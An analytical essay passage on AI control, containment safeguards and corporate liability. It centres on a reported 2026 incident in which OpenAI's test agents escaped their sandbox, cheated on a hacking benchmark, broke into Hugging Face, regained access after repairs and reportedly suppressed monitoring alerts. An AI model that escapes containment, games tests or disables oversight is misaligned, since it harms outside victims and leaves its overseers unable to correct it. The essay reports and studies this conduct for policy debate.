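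Software companies have adopted AI much faster than hospitals, and the firm studied by He and colleagues handed most of its coding to AI within a year. AI developers also use their own systems before anyone else can, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to contain a system that its developer cannot control.

Kapoor and Narayanan limited the argument themselves in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They explained that they expected gradual effects on jobs because adoption is slow. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Attackers do not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits, and neither does an agent that has escaped.

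### Safety outside the model

Developers try to make AI safe mainly by training models to behave well and refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, and their 2025 essay explains why. A criminal who wants to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords might, for example, use AI to search social media for likely victims and write each of them a persuasive email. The model that writes the emails lacks the information to distinguish fraud from marketing, so training it to refuse would block honest users or fail to stop the criminal. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training offer better protection, and companies already use them against scams written by people.

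This is a good argument about people who conceal their purpose from a model. It is weaker when an agent plans all the steps itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Such an agent has the information about how the steps fit together, so it matters a great deal whether its training has made it unwilling to take them.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not want a person to approve every action either. They thought this would make automation so slow that the person would become a rubber stamp, or the company would be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They proposed methods that engineers already use for dangerous machinery and computer networks. The landlord could use several of them on its letting agent, and they differ in how much they ask of its staff:

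| Safeguard | What the landlord does | What its staff must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the agent only the records and money its job requires | How much access the job requires |
| Fail-safe | Keeps every tenancy unchanged if the agent breaks down | Which fallback is safe |
| Circuit breaker | Stops the agent if rents rise by more than 5 per cent in a week | Where to set the limit, and when to restart |
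| Reversible actions | Delays each eviction by a month so that staff can cancel it | Whether a particular eviction is wrong |
| Monitoring | Sets an alarm for unusual conduct | Whether the conduct behind an alarm is harmful |
| Audits | Sends inspectors to examine a sample of decisions | Whether the agent's decisions are good |

Staff can set access rights, fallbacks and limits in advance, based on what they know about their business. These safeguards could therefore keep working even when the agent's decisions are too many or too difficult for people to follow. But cancelling an eviction, answering an alarm and auditing a decision all require somebody to judge the agent's work, so they become less reliable as oversight declines.

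Even the safeguards in the first group can fail if the agent looks for ways around them. A limit on rent increases is useless if the agent also writes the rent records. An agent that is allowed to pay contractors up to $1,000 at a time could do a lot of damage with a thousand payments. OpenAI put its agents in separate, restricted environments, and they found a way out. With restrictions, people don't have to understand everything an agent does, but somebody still has to build ones that a very capable agent cannot get around.

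The safeguards that depend on judgement may also weaken at the top of a company. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan expects AI to take over most of Tim Cook's decision-making at Apple. A chief executive in that position could still limit what the AI was allowed to do, but he would be close to becoming the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about.

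### When competition rewards weaker safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber was notoriously lax about safety and had to sell its self-driving unit.

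They admitted that social media had gone differently. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither markets nor regulators did much about the possible harm. When a car crashes, everyone knows whose car it was, but researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users. The landlord's agent could cause both kinds of harm. Tenants would quickly notice if it turned off their heating, but a nurse whose application it rejected might never find out why.

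Suppose the landlord requires its staff to approve every payment above $10,000, and the delays cost it $200,000 a year. Without the rule, the agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $40 million in damage, of which $10 million would fall on the landlord and the rest on tenants and neighbours. The landlord's own expected loss is only $100,000 a year, so it saves money by dropping the rule. If the law made it pay for all the damage, its expected loss would be $400,000 a year and it would keep the rule.

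Narayanan and Kapoor would use this approach to stop a race between companies to cut safety. They point out that governments have dealt with such races before, in meatpacking, mining and steamboats, by making companies bear the cost of their carelessness. But a safeguard can also become more expensive as AI improves. If the agent became so good at its job that the delays cost $500,000 a year, the landlord would drop the rule again, unless the likely damage had grown too. Regulators would have to keep raising the penalty or make the safeguard compulsory.

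AI developers themselves no longer claim that the market has set a safe speed for development. The Indian Express's *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

### What they agreed with the forecasters of *AI 2027*

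*AI as Normal Technology* came out in the same month as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The two groups of authors later set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built what they called strong AGI, which could do virtually everything people can do at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that nothing would be normal if somebody built and deployed such a system within ten years.

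Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that ordinary controls would contain a system that surpassed people at everything. They think no laboratory can build such a system soon, because it would need long experience of the real world. The three forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their own view will have failed if the forecasters are right.

Both sides also agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They thought no current system should have autonomous control over anything critical, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or technology companies. By this standard, no one should yet create an AI-run firm of any importance.

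If alignment stayed unsolved, the forecasters expected other methods of control to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought those methods would help people manage it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters' side, rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment.

The same reply objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's classification of catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk. They used the word to mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero, not that the risk was imaginary. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then ruled this out. But the astronomers kept measuring because 2 per cent was alarming, so a risk that is speculative in this sense should be investigated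 quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority.

### What they conceded in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They found that many safety researchers treated the incidents as an alignment failure, while security specialists blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor sided mostly with the security specialists. They wrote that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and that the law should make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

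But they denied that old security methods would be enough. Controlling agents is "not a solved problem", they wrote, and people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment in research, in tools that companies can use, and in organisations that make sure the tools are adopted. They were "cautiously optimistic" that control could keep up. This position is much weaker than the claim that AI will go on serving its deployers, because it depends on investments that companies may not make.

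Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a developer is building and testing a system. Slow adoption did not protect against the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during a test. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

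The admission about companies most weakens their original argument, which relied on companies having good commercial reasons to stay in control of their AI. It will not surprise critics of corporate power, who already expect companies to take profitable risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought other parts of their view had held up. They had expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, giving people time to respond. The agents' behaviour did become public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely, though Narayanan and Kapoor left open whether this would change how companies behave.

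This is evidence for gradual change, but it comes only from incidents that somebody discovered. The Nation reported that outside investigators had to uncover many of them and that OpenAI had not confirmed others. An agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record, so the record cannot show that all agents that try to hide their tracks do it badly.

### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

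Other critics accept that AI is becoming more capable but do not expect companies to stay in control of it. They fear both corporate power and the loss of control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a way to think about the two together in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper distinguishes two routes to an *existential catastrophe*, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The *decisive* route is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

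In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A few technology conglomerates control the most capable AI, the richest 0.1 per cent of people own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake videos have destroyed people's trust in what they see. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin, and because people no longer trust governments or one another, nobody can organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

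Critics of corporate power already complain about many of the harms in this story, such as unemployment, surveillance and concentrated wealth. If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing these harms now would also protect humanity's survival, so these critics do not have to choose between the two goals. But the story gives little support to the objection that companies can lose control of their AI. Much of it could happen with AI systems that do what their users want, and those users include the criminals who attack the grids.

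Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis can spread. The pandemic is good evidence of rapid spread but not of permanent collapse, because most countries recovered. She also considered the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms, and answered that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. Better monitoring is a sensible research programme, but it leaves the probability of the accumulative route unknown.

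Narayanan and Kapoor compared their concerns with Kasirzadeh's and worried about the present course of capitalism even without cyberattackers. They thought inequality, the loss of a free press and concentrated power were serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. If AI is a normal technology, they argued, these dangers matter far more than catastrophic ones. Their argument for this priority relies on the forecast that AI will be a normal technology, so it is weaker if that forecast is wrong.

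### Progressives who fear both

In 2025 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, warned both that AI could enrich billionaires at workers' expense and that people could lose control of it. That December he called for a moratorium on new data centres. The Contrarian, which mocked him as a "newly-converted doomer", reported that he visited Yudkowsky's research institute in 2026. A moratorium would slow the companies whichever fear is better founded, though it could also protect those that already have data centres from new competitors.

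In September 2026, The Nation urged other progressives to take the danger seriously. It was surprised that so many had dismissed the incidents as marketing instead of using them against the companies. By then Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta that its agents had hacked one. Researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code library that programmers across the industry use. OpenAI described the agents' actions there as "benign".

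The Nation concluded from this that the engineers were not competent to handle the dangers they had created. It also noted that criminals could direct a similar swarm of agents at government websites or the machines that filter drinking water. It advised being afraid and regulating aggressively, and complained that most of the measures Anthropic's chief executive had proposed were voluntary.

A progressive who takes this advice gives up the prediction claim but keeps the responsibility claim in full. She can still believe that a law on tenant screening should come first, but she can no longer dismiss loss of control as fantasy and has to compare the two dangers.

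### How the two dangers combine

A company's power makes its loss of control more dangerous. Suppose a corporate landlord comes to own most of the homes in a city and lets its AI agent sign leases, pay contractors and negotiate with banks. If the staff then find that they cannot correct the agent, it already controls the homes, money and contracts that the landlord spent years collecting. An agent that escaped the control of a landlord with ten flats would have to acquire all of these from owners who would resist.

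The agent would not gain all of the landlord's power, because much of a company's power depends on other people's willingness to deal with it. Once they knew what had happened, banks could freeze the landlord's accounts and courts could suspend its evictions. But a landlord that housed most of the city would be hard to cut off without making people homeless. It might also have used its influence earlier to defeat the rules that would have kept its agent under control.

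Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this danger as an exception to their optimism. Markets normally drive a careless company out of business, but a very powerful one "might take down civilization with it". Their example was an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere when it misbehaves. They considered the concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and wanted governments to prevent that concentration by spreading powerful AI more widely.

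Safety researchers often want fewer AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor described the conflict this creates: keeping a superintelligence under control may require a few closely supervised developers, while protecting people from powerful companies requires many independent ones. Kasirzadeh proposed combining the two approaches, with central supervision of the most advanced AI and a network of regulators watching for harm in each part of the economy. This would limit the number of developers and keep them monitored, but the central supervisor would itself become very powerful.

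How much the conflict matters depends on how far the damage would spread. Suppose one developer supplies the agents for every landlord in the country, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that it loses control of them. A government breaks it into five companies, each with a fifth of the customers and the same 2 per cent chance. If a company's agents can harm only its own customers' tenants, each tenant's risk stays at 2 per cent. If the five companies also use different models that fail independently, the chance of a disaster that hits every tenant in the same year falls to about one in 300 million.

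However, if any escaped agent could harm the whole country, the break-up would raise the yearly chance of a national disaster from 2 per cent to almost 10 per cent. Someone who fears both dangers therefore has good reason to support breaking up AI companies while a failure would harm only the company's own customers, and to hesitate once the harm would spread beyond them.

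## Who answers when a company loses control

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Many safety researchers took this as a warning that companies are losing control of their AI, while many critics of corporate power saw ordinary negligence and feared that talk of lost control would help OpenAI escape blame.

### Sixty-four days

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and searched other companies' computers for the test answers. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had tested that model with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

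Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the break-in. They also used OpenAI's disclosures to piece together what the company knew and when it acted:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
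| 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Let the agents continue |
| 27 June | A security alert flagged unusual activity in the research environment | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert revealed that agents had administrator access to a shared server | Made partial repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced a breach on 16 July | Did not yet know its agents were responsible |
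| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to connect the agents with the break-in | Began stopping the tests |
| 23–29 July | The company shut its research models down in stages | Found the last one still running on 29 July |

Sixty-four days passed between the first warning and the last shutdown. OpenAI explained that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know the significance of what another team had seen in late May. Accounts also differ on how the company found out. California later sued OpenAI, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised the alarm and the company then notified Hugging Face.

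The attack did not help the agents get the score they were pursuing. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But they had read that the test would also check how they found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The attack did not serve OpenAI either, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that AI will keep serving the aims of those who deploy it.

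Anthropic, Meta and Google had this problem too. Google admitted that its Gemini system had hacked three companies, according to Common Dreams. California says in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

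### Critics who blamed the management

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blamed the company. In an interview excerpted by the AI Now Institute, where she works, she said OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have "perfectly prevented this incident". In her view, OpenAI benefits from describing its models as autonomous, because this excuses the company and makes its products look unstoppable.

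Nguyen and her co-authors, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar, made a similar case in a Princeton report on *AI model hazards*, their term for conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held legally responsible. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in a summary of the report that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". They worry that an investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did will help the company present the incident as a novel mystery. They would start with the people who set the agents' goals, loosened the rules and decided to resume the test. They also considered it significant that OpenAI had fired three researchers who warned about its internal processes.

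Virginia Dignum was responding to Yoshua Bengio, who had written about agents willing to cheat and deceive. She argued that the way people describe such incidents affects which remedies they seek, The Indian Express reports. People who ask what the agent "wants" tend to turn to technical alignment research and treat the incidents as an inevitable part of building new kinds of intelligence, while those who ask what the company did turn to compulsory testing, duties to report incidents and liability for foreseeable harm. When companies call such incidents unavoidable, she wrote, they turn "a controllable business decision" into "an uncontrollable technical fatality".

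Her warning is useful, but the two approaches are compatible. Aircraft investigators study both why a wing cracked and who skipped the inspection, and studying the crack does not free the airline from liability.

In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio objected to picturing 1,200 agents as separate minds. He pointed out that they can be one model run 1,200 times, with many chances to catch a mistake or repeat it. He worried less about intelligence emerging in machines than about the human intelligence that builds and deploys them and then "hides behind the results".

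OpenAI's own account gives some support to his point about repetition. One agent paused after noting that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The landlord's frightened clerk might at least have asked a colleague with a different background, or a lawyer who could lose her licence.

Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, conceded more to the safety researchers than the others did. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, she accepted that an agent attacking an outside company was exactly what they had described for years while enthusiasts dismissed it as speculative. But she thought fear of an all-powerful machine would produce the wrong laws. Her example was the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress unveiled the day after OpenAI admitted its involvement. The bill would require large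 AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Klonick wrote that the models escaped "because someone left the door open" and that "Congress should regulate the door". She wanted independent audits of how companies contain their systems, security standards for internal tests, mandatory incident reports and liability for harm to outsiders. She noted that most existing and proposed rules do not cover what AI companies do with unreleased systems.

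She is right that a kill switch would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time but did not know that it should. Still, the company took ten days, from 19 to 29 July, to find and stop the last of the models. A legal duty to be able to stop everything quickly would have shortened that period.

### Researchers who saw a warning

Bengio called the break-in "a real-world case that should serve as a wake-up call". He wrote that controlled tests had shown for months that agents would cheat and deceive to achieve goals nobody intended. He expected more such attacks if development continued on its present course.

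In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander acknowledged in OpenAI's favour that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards, and that a better test environment might have contained the agents. He did not think these facts made the incident any less a case of misalignment. He compared the agents to the paperclip maximiser, which, like Musk's strawberry picker, does only what its owner asked.

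The Swedish writer Olle Häggström used the same comparison against Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor who had said that the models did not develop an agenda of their own. In *Going rogue*, Häggström agreed with Buckley about the facts. But he argued that people hear "it didn't go rogue" as reassurance, and that an AI that relentlessly pursues the goal its owner gave it can be just as dangerous as one that invents a goal.

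This is a good reply to anyone who is reassured by where the agents' goal came from. It is less effective against Khlaaf or Klonick, who accepted that something dangerous had happened but disagreed about where to look for the cause.

In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described an "open secret" among AI developers: they had long expected an incident like this one, and the best scientists and engineers in the world still do not know how to prevent it. Yet the law she asked for is close to Klonick's. She wanted companies to test their best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter, and suggested that governments could eventually borrow from banking, where teams of examiners work inside the largest banks. A legislature could satisfy both Toner and Klonick without deciding whether the agents had gone rogue.

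Ajeya Cotra made the strongest claim, writing in a passage quoted by The Nation that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had helped to write the outside researchers' report, so her impression deserves attention. But nobody has a way to measure progress toward a takeover, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those the agents managed. To take over, they would have needed to hide for much longer, obtain resources their owner could not cut off, and withstand people who were trying to stop them.

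### A preventable failure can still be a loss of control

Much of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, whether it controlled its agents at the time, and whether the same precautions would work on more capable systems.

OpenAI could almost certainly have prevented it. It had three warnings before 10 July, and ending the test after any of them would probably have been enough. The earlier warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since the staff who dismissed the June alert may have seen many others that came to nothing. That excuse is weaker for the 5 July alert, which showed agents had taken over a shared server. Saxe, an expert quoted by Scientific American, thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world, though he admitted he did not know the details of how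 it was set up.

Toner's remark that nobody knows how to prevent such incidents rests on evidence about the agents' tendency to cheat, which developers cannot yet reliably train out of them. Khlaaf's remark that basic engineering would have prevented the incidents is about how the agents were contained. The two remarks are compatible, because developers can contain an agent even if they cannot remove its tendency to cheat.

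Whether OpenAI was in control is harder to settle because control has several parts. Nguyen and colleagues could fairly point out that the company owned the agents throughout and kept the power to switch them off. OpenAI's published timeline lists no attempt by an agent to prevent a shutdown. But for nearly two weeks, including the days of the attack, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing on the internet, so it had no reason to switch them off.

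OpenAI's one serious attempt to correct the agents also failed. It revoked their access and rebuilt the damaged server, but on 8 July, the day its timeline lists the rebuilt server, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. This is the episode's best evidence for a loss of control in the narrow sense that worries safety researchers, but it is limited because the staff were repairing the server without understanding what had damaged it. If they had known, they might have stopped the test and succeeded at once.

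A company has control of its AI agents only if that control is reliable. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time and then recovered it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says the company lost control of its models and did not notice for several days. Nobody has shown that the agents could not be controlled, but OpenAI still lost control of them, just as a farmer who forgets to shut a gate loses control of his bull even though he could have kept it in the field.

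California's lawyers likewise call the attack "entirely foreseeable" in their complaint while describing it as a loss of control. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. OpenAI's agents mostly fit the first description, since the company could still turn them off when it found them. Critics can therefore be right to reject the word "rogue", but rejecting it doesn't refute the objection.

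### Whether the same precautions would hold abler systems

The break-in is poor evidence about how well careful containment works, because OpenAI was not containing its agents carefully. Khlaaf may be right that basic practices would have prevented *this* incident, but that does not show how well they would work against a system several years more advanced.

The outside investigation, which METR carried out with Redwood Research, did not fill the gap. METR acknowledged that its report did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach went or whether the planned repairs would work. Higgins, a critic of the alarm, complained about these omissions, but they are just as inconvenient for those who raised it. He also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, asking what people should expect of much more powerful models if they cannot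 contain one this capable. The question is fair, but Hobbhahn assumes that OpenAI could not contain the model, when the company had hardly tried its best.

Precautions that are good enough today may not stay that way. If each agent in a test environment had a one in 1,000 chance of getting out, and 1,200 agents tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70 per cent, and it might then tell the others how. Stronger precautions might cut each agent's chance to one in 100,000, and the chance of at least one escape to about 1.2 per cent. If the next model were ten times as likely to find a gap, that figure would rise to about 11 per cent.

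If agents running on the same model tend to fail in the same way, as Salvaggio argued, 1,200 copies would amount to far fewer than 1,200 separate attempts. The real figures would then be lower, but they would still change in the same direction. The builder of the test environment has to improve it at least as fast as the agents improve at escaping, and neither side of the dispute has shown whether builders can.

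Some later evidence favours the pessimists. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's lawsuit cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a later OpenAI research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If the lawsuit describes these findings accurately, monitoring, a basic precaution, may weaken as companies need it more. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* predicts more significant incidents because capability is advancing while gaps in alignment and control remain.

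An air gap, which physically separates a computer from every outside network, does not depend on anyone understanding the agent, so it should remain effective longer than monitoring. But it also prevents the agent from doing most of the work a company wants from it. The landlord could protect the tenants by keeping its letting agent on a sealed computer, but the agent could then no longer answer their letters. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who are optimistic about control, concede that the problem is unsolved.

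### Why an owner can be liable without being in control

The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes an expert who said, of other accounts that OpenAI's agents had reached, that "the front door was left open". The headline compares the AI to a bear, and courts established long ago that a bear's keeper is liable for the harm it does if it escapes.

A person who has suffered harm must usually prove *negligence*, meaning that the other side failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the victim does not have to prove this. English and American courts have traditionally held the keeper of a wild animal liable for the injuries it causes, even if it broke out of a sound, locked cage. One reason for this rule is that people cannot fully control wild animals.

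Courts extended the idea to dangerous activities. In the 1868 English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, a mill owner had to pay after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives. They generally ask whether an activity is unusual and whether it remains highly dangerous even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

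Under this legal test, a company could be liable whether Khlaaf or Toner is right. If ordinary engineering can make tests of hacking agents safe, as Khlaaf argues, a company that skips that engineering has been negligent. If nobody knows how to prevent such incidents, as Toner argues, testing the agents resembles blasting with explosives, and there is a case for making the company pay however careful it was.

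Strict liability would also help victims who cannot find out what happened inside the company. Suppose the landlord's agent empties a tenant's bank account. To prove negligence, the tenant has to show what the staff knew, which alerts they ignored and what a careful landlord would have done, and the landlord holds nearly all of that evidence. Under strict liability, she would mainly have to prove that the landlord's agent took the money.

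It is unclear whether courts would apply the rule to AI agents. They have usually reserved it for physical dangers, such as a flooded mine, while the harm from an AI agent could be copied data or a stolen password. Anthony Aguirre has proposed strict liability for the most autonomous systems, which would probably require legislation.

California has taken a smaller step with a law, AB 316. Anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously. Les Leopold, in an opinion article for Common Dreams, described this as the end of the "AI did it, not me" defence, but noted that the law does not make the company automatically liable. A company can still argue that its AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

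Nguyen and colleagues have most reason to worry about the language of rogue agents when a company's responsibility depends on whether it could have foreseen what its AI did. A company that isn't allowed to argue that the machine acted alone can still argue that nobody could have expected the machine to act as it did, and headlines about an astonishing new form of intelligence make this sound more plausible.

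But the safety researchers' warnings, which some critics consider marketing, undermine that defence. If developers had expected such an incident for years, as Toner says, then OpenAI could have foreseen it. In its complaint, California uses the company's own statements to argue this, noting that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

### Crimes that require an intention

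Criminal law is harder to apply. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute it, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Leopold pointed out that a human hacker who did the same things could face prison.

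The Act also lets victims sue for certain losses, but they generally have to show that somebody violated the Act, so the lack of intent may be an obstacle there too.

A company that deliberately sends agents to rob a competitor commits the crime itself, just as a burglar who uses a crowbar does. But if its agents do this against its wishes, the company may have committed no crime under this Act. So critics of corporate power are right that "we lost control" can work as an excuse, at least in a criminal court.

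A prosecutor could try to show that staff knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. This would be difficult in OpenAI's case because the team that noticed unauthorised internet access in May and the leaders who managed the July repairs each knew only part of what was happening. Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" describes this kind of arrangement well, though such arrangements can also arise without machines.

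Legislatures can close the gap without assuming that companies always control their AI. English law makes it an offence for owners to let a dog be dangerously out of control, even if they never wanted it to bite anyone. A similar offence for AI would punish a company for losing control of a dangerous agent. Leopold wanted to amend the law so that executives could not escape responsibility by delegating illegal acts to a machine, and he thought one serious prosecution could change the industry's behaviour almost overnight. That may be optimistic. A harsh criminal law could also discourage companies from reporting incidents, and the public learned about many incidents through such reports.

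### The investigations in late 2026

By mid-November 2026, American officials had opened many inquiries, but no court had decided who was responsible for the July break-in. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 15 October that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Nguyen and colleagues also listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, a coalition of state attorneys general, and California, Alabama, Montana and Florida individually.

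Delaware joined them in November. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that the state's Department of Justice had subpoenaed OpenAI, a year after approving the company's restructuring as a for-profit business. On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that the investigation may not lead to charges.

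California has gone furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and for creating a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

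California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, each of the two companies named would owe no more than $200,000 in penalties. The court might count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements to customers, but the ordered changes and the forfeited profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

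At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to children and other users. California's new case came after these complaints about present harms, which is slight evidence against the fear that alarm about loss of control would push them aside.

Public Citizen, a consumer group that has campaigned against corporate power for half a century, joined other non-profit organisations in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California sued OpenAI. The Russian trade publication Sostav, relaying the American outlet MediaPost, reports in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* that the groups want the companies to suspend further development of AI because the companies cannot adequately control the systems they are building. Bonta is suing OpenAI on a different ground, that it failed to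 take precautions he says were available.
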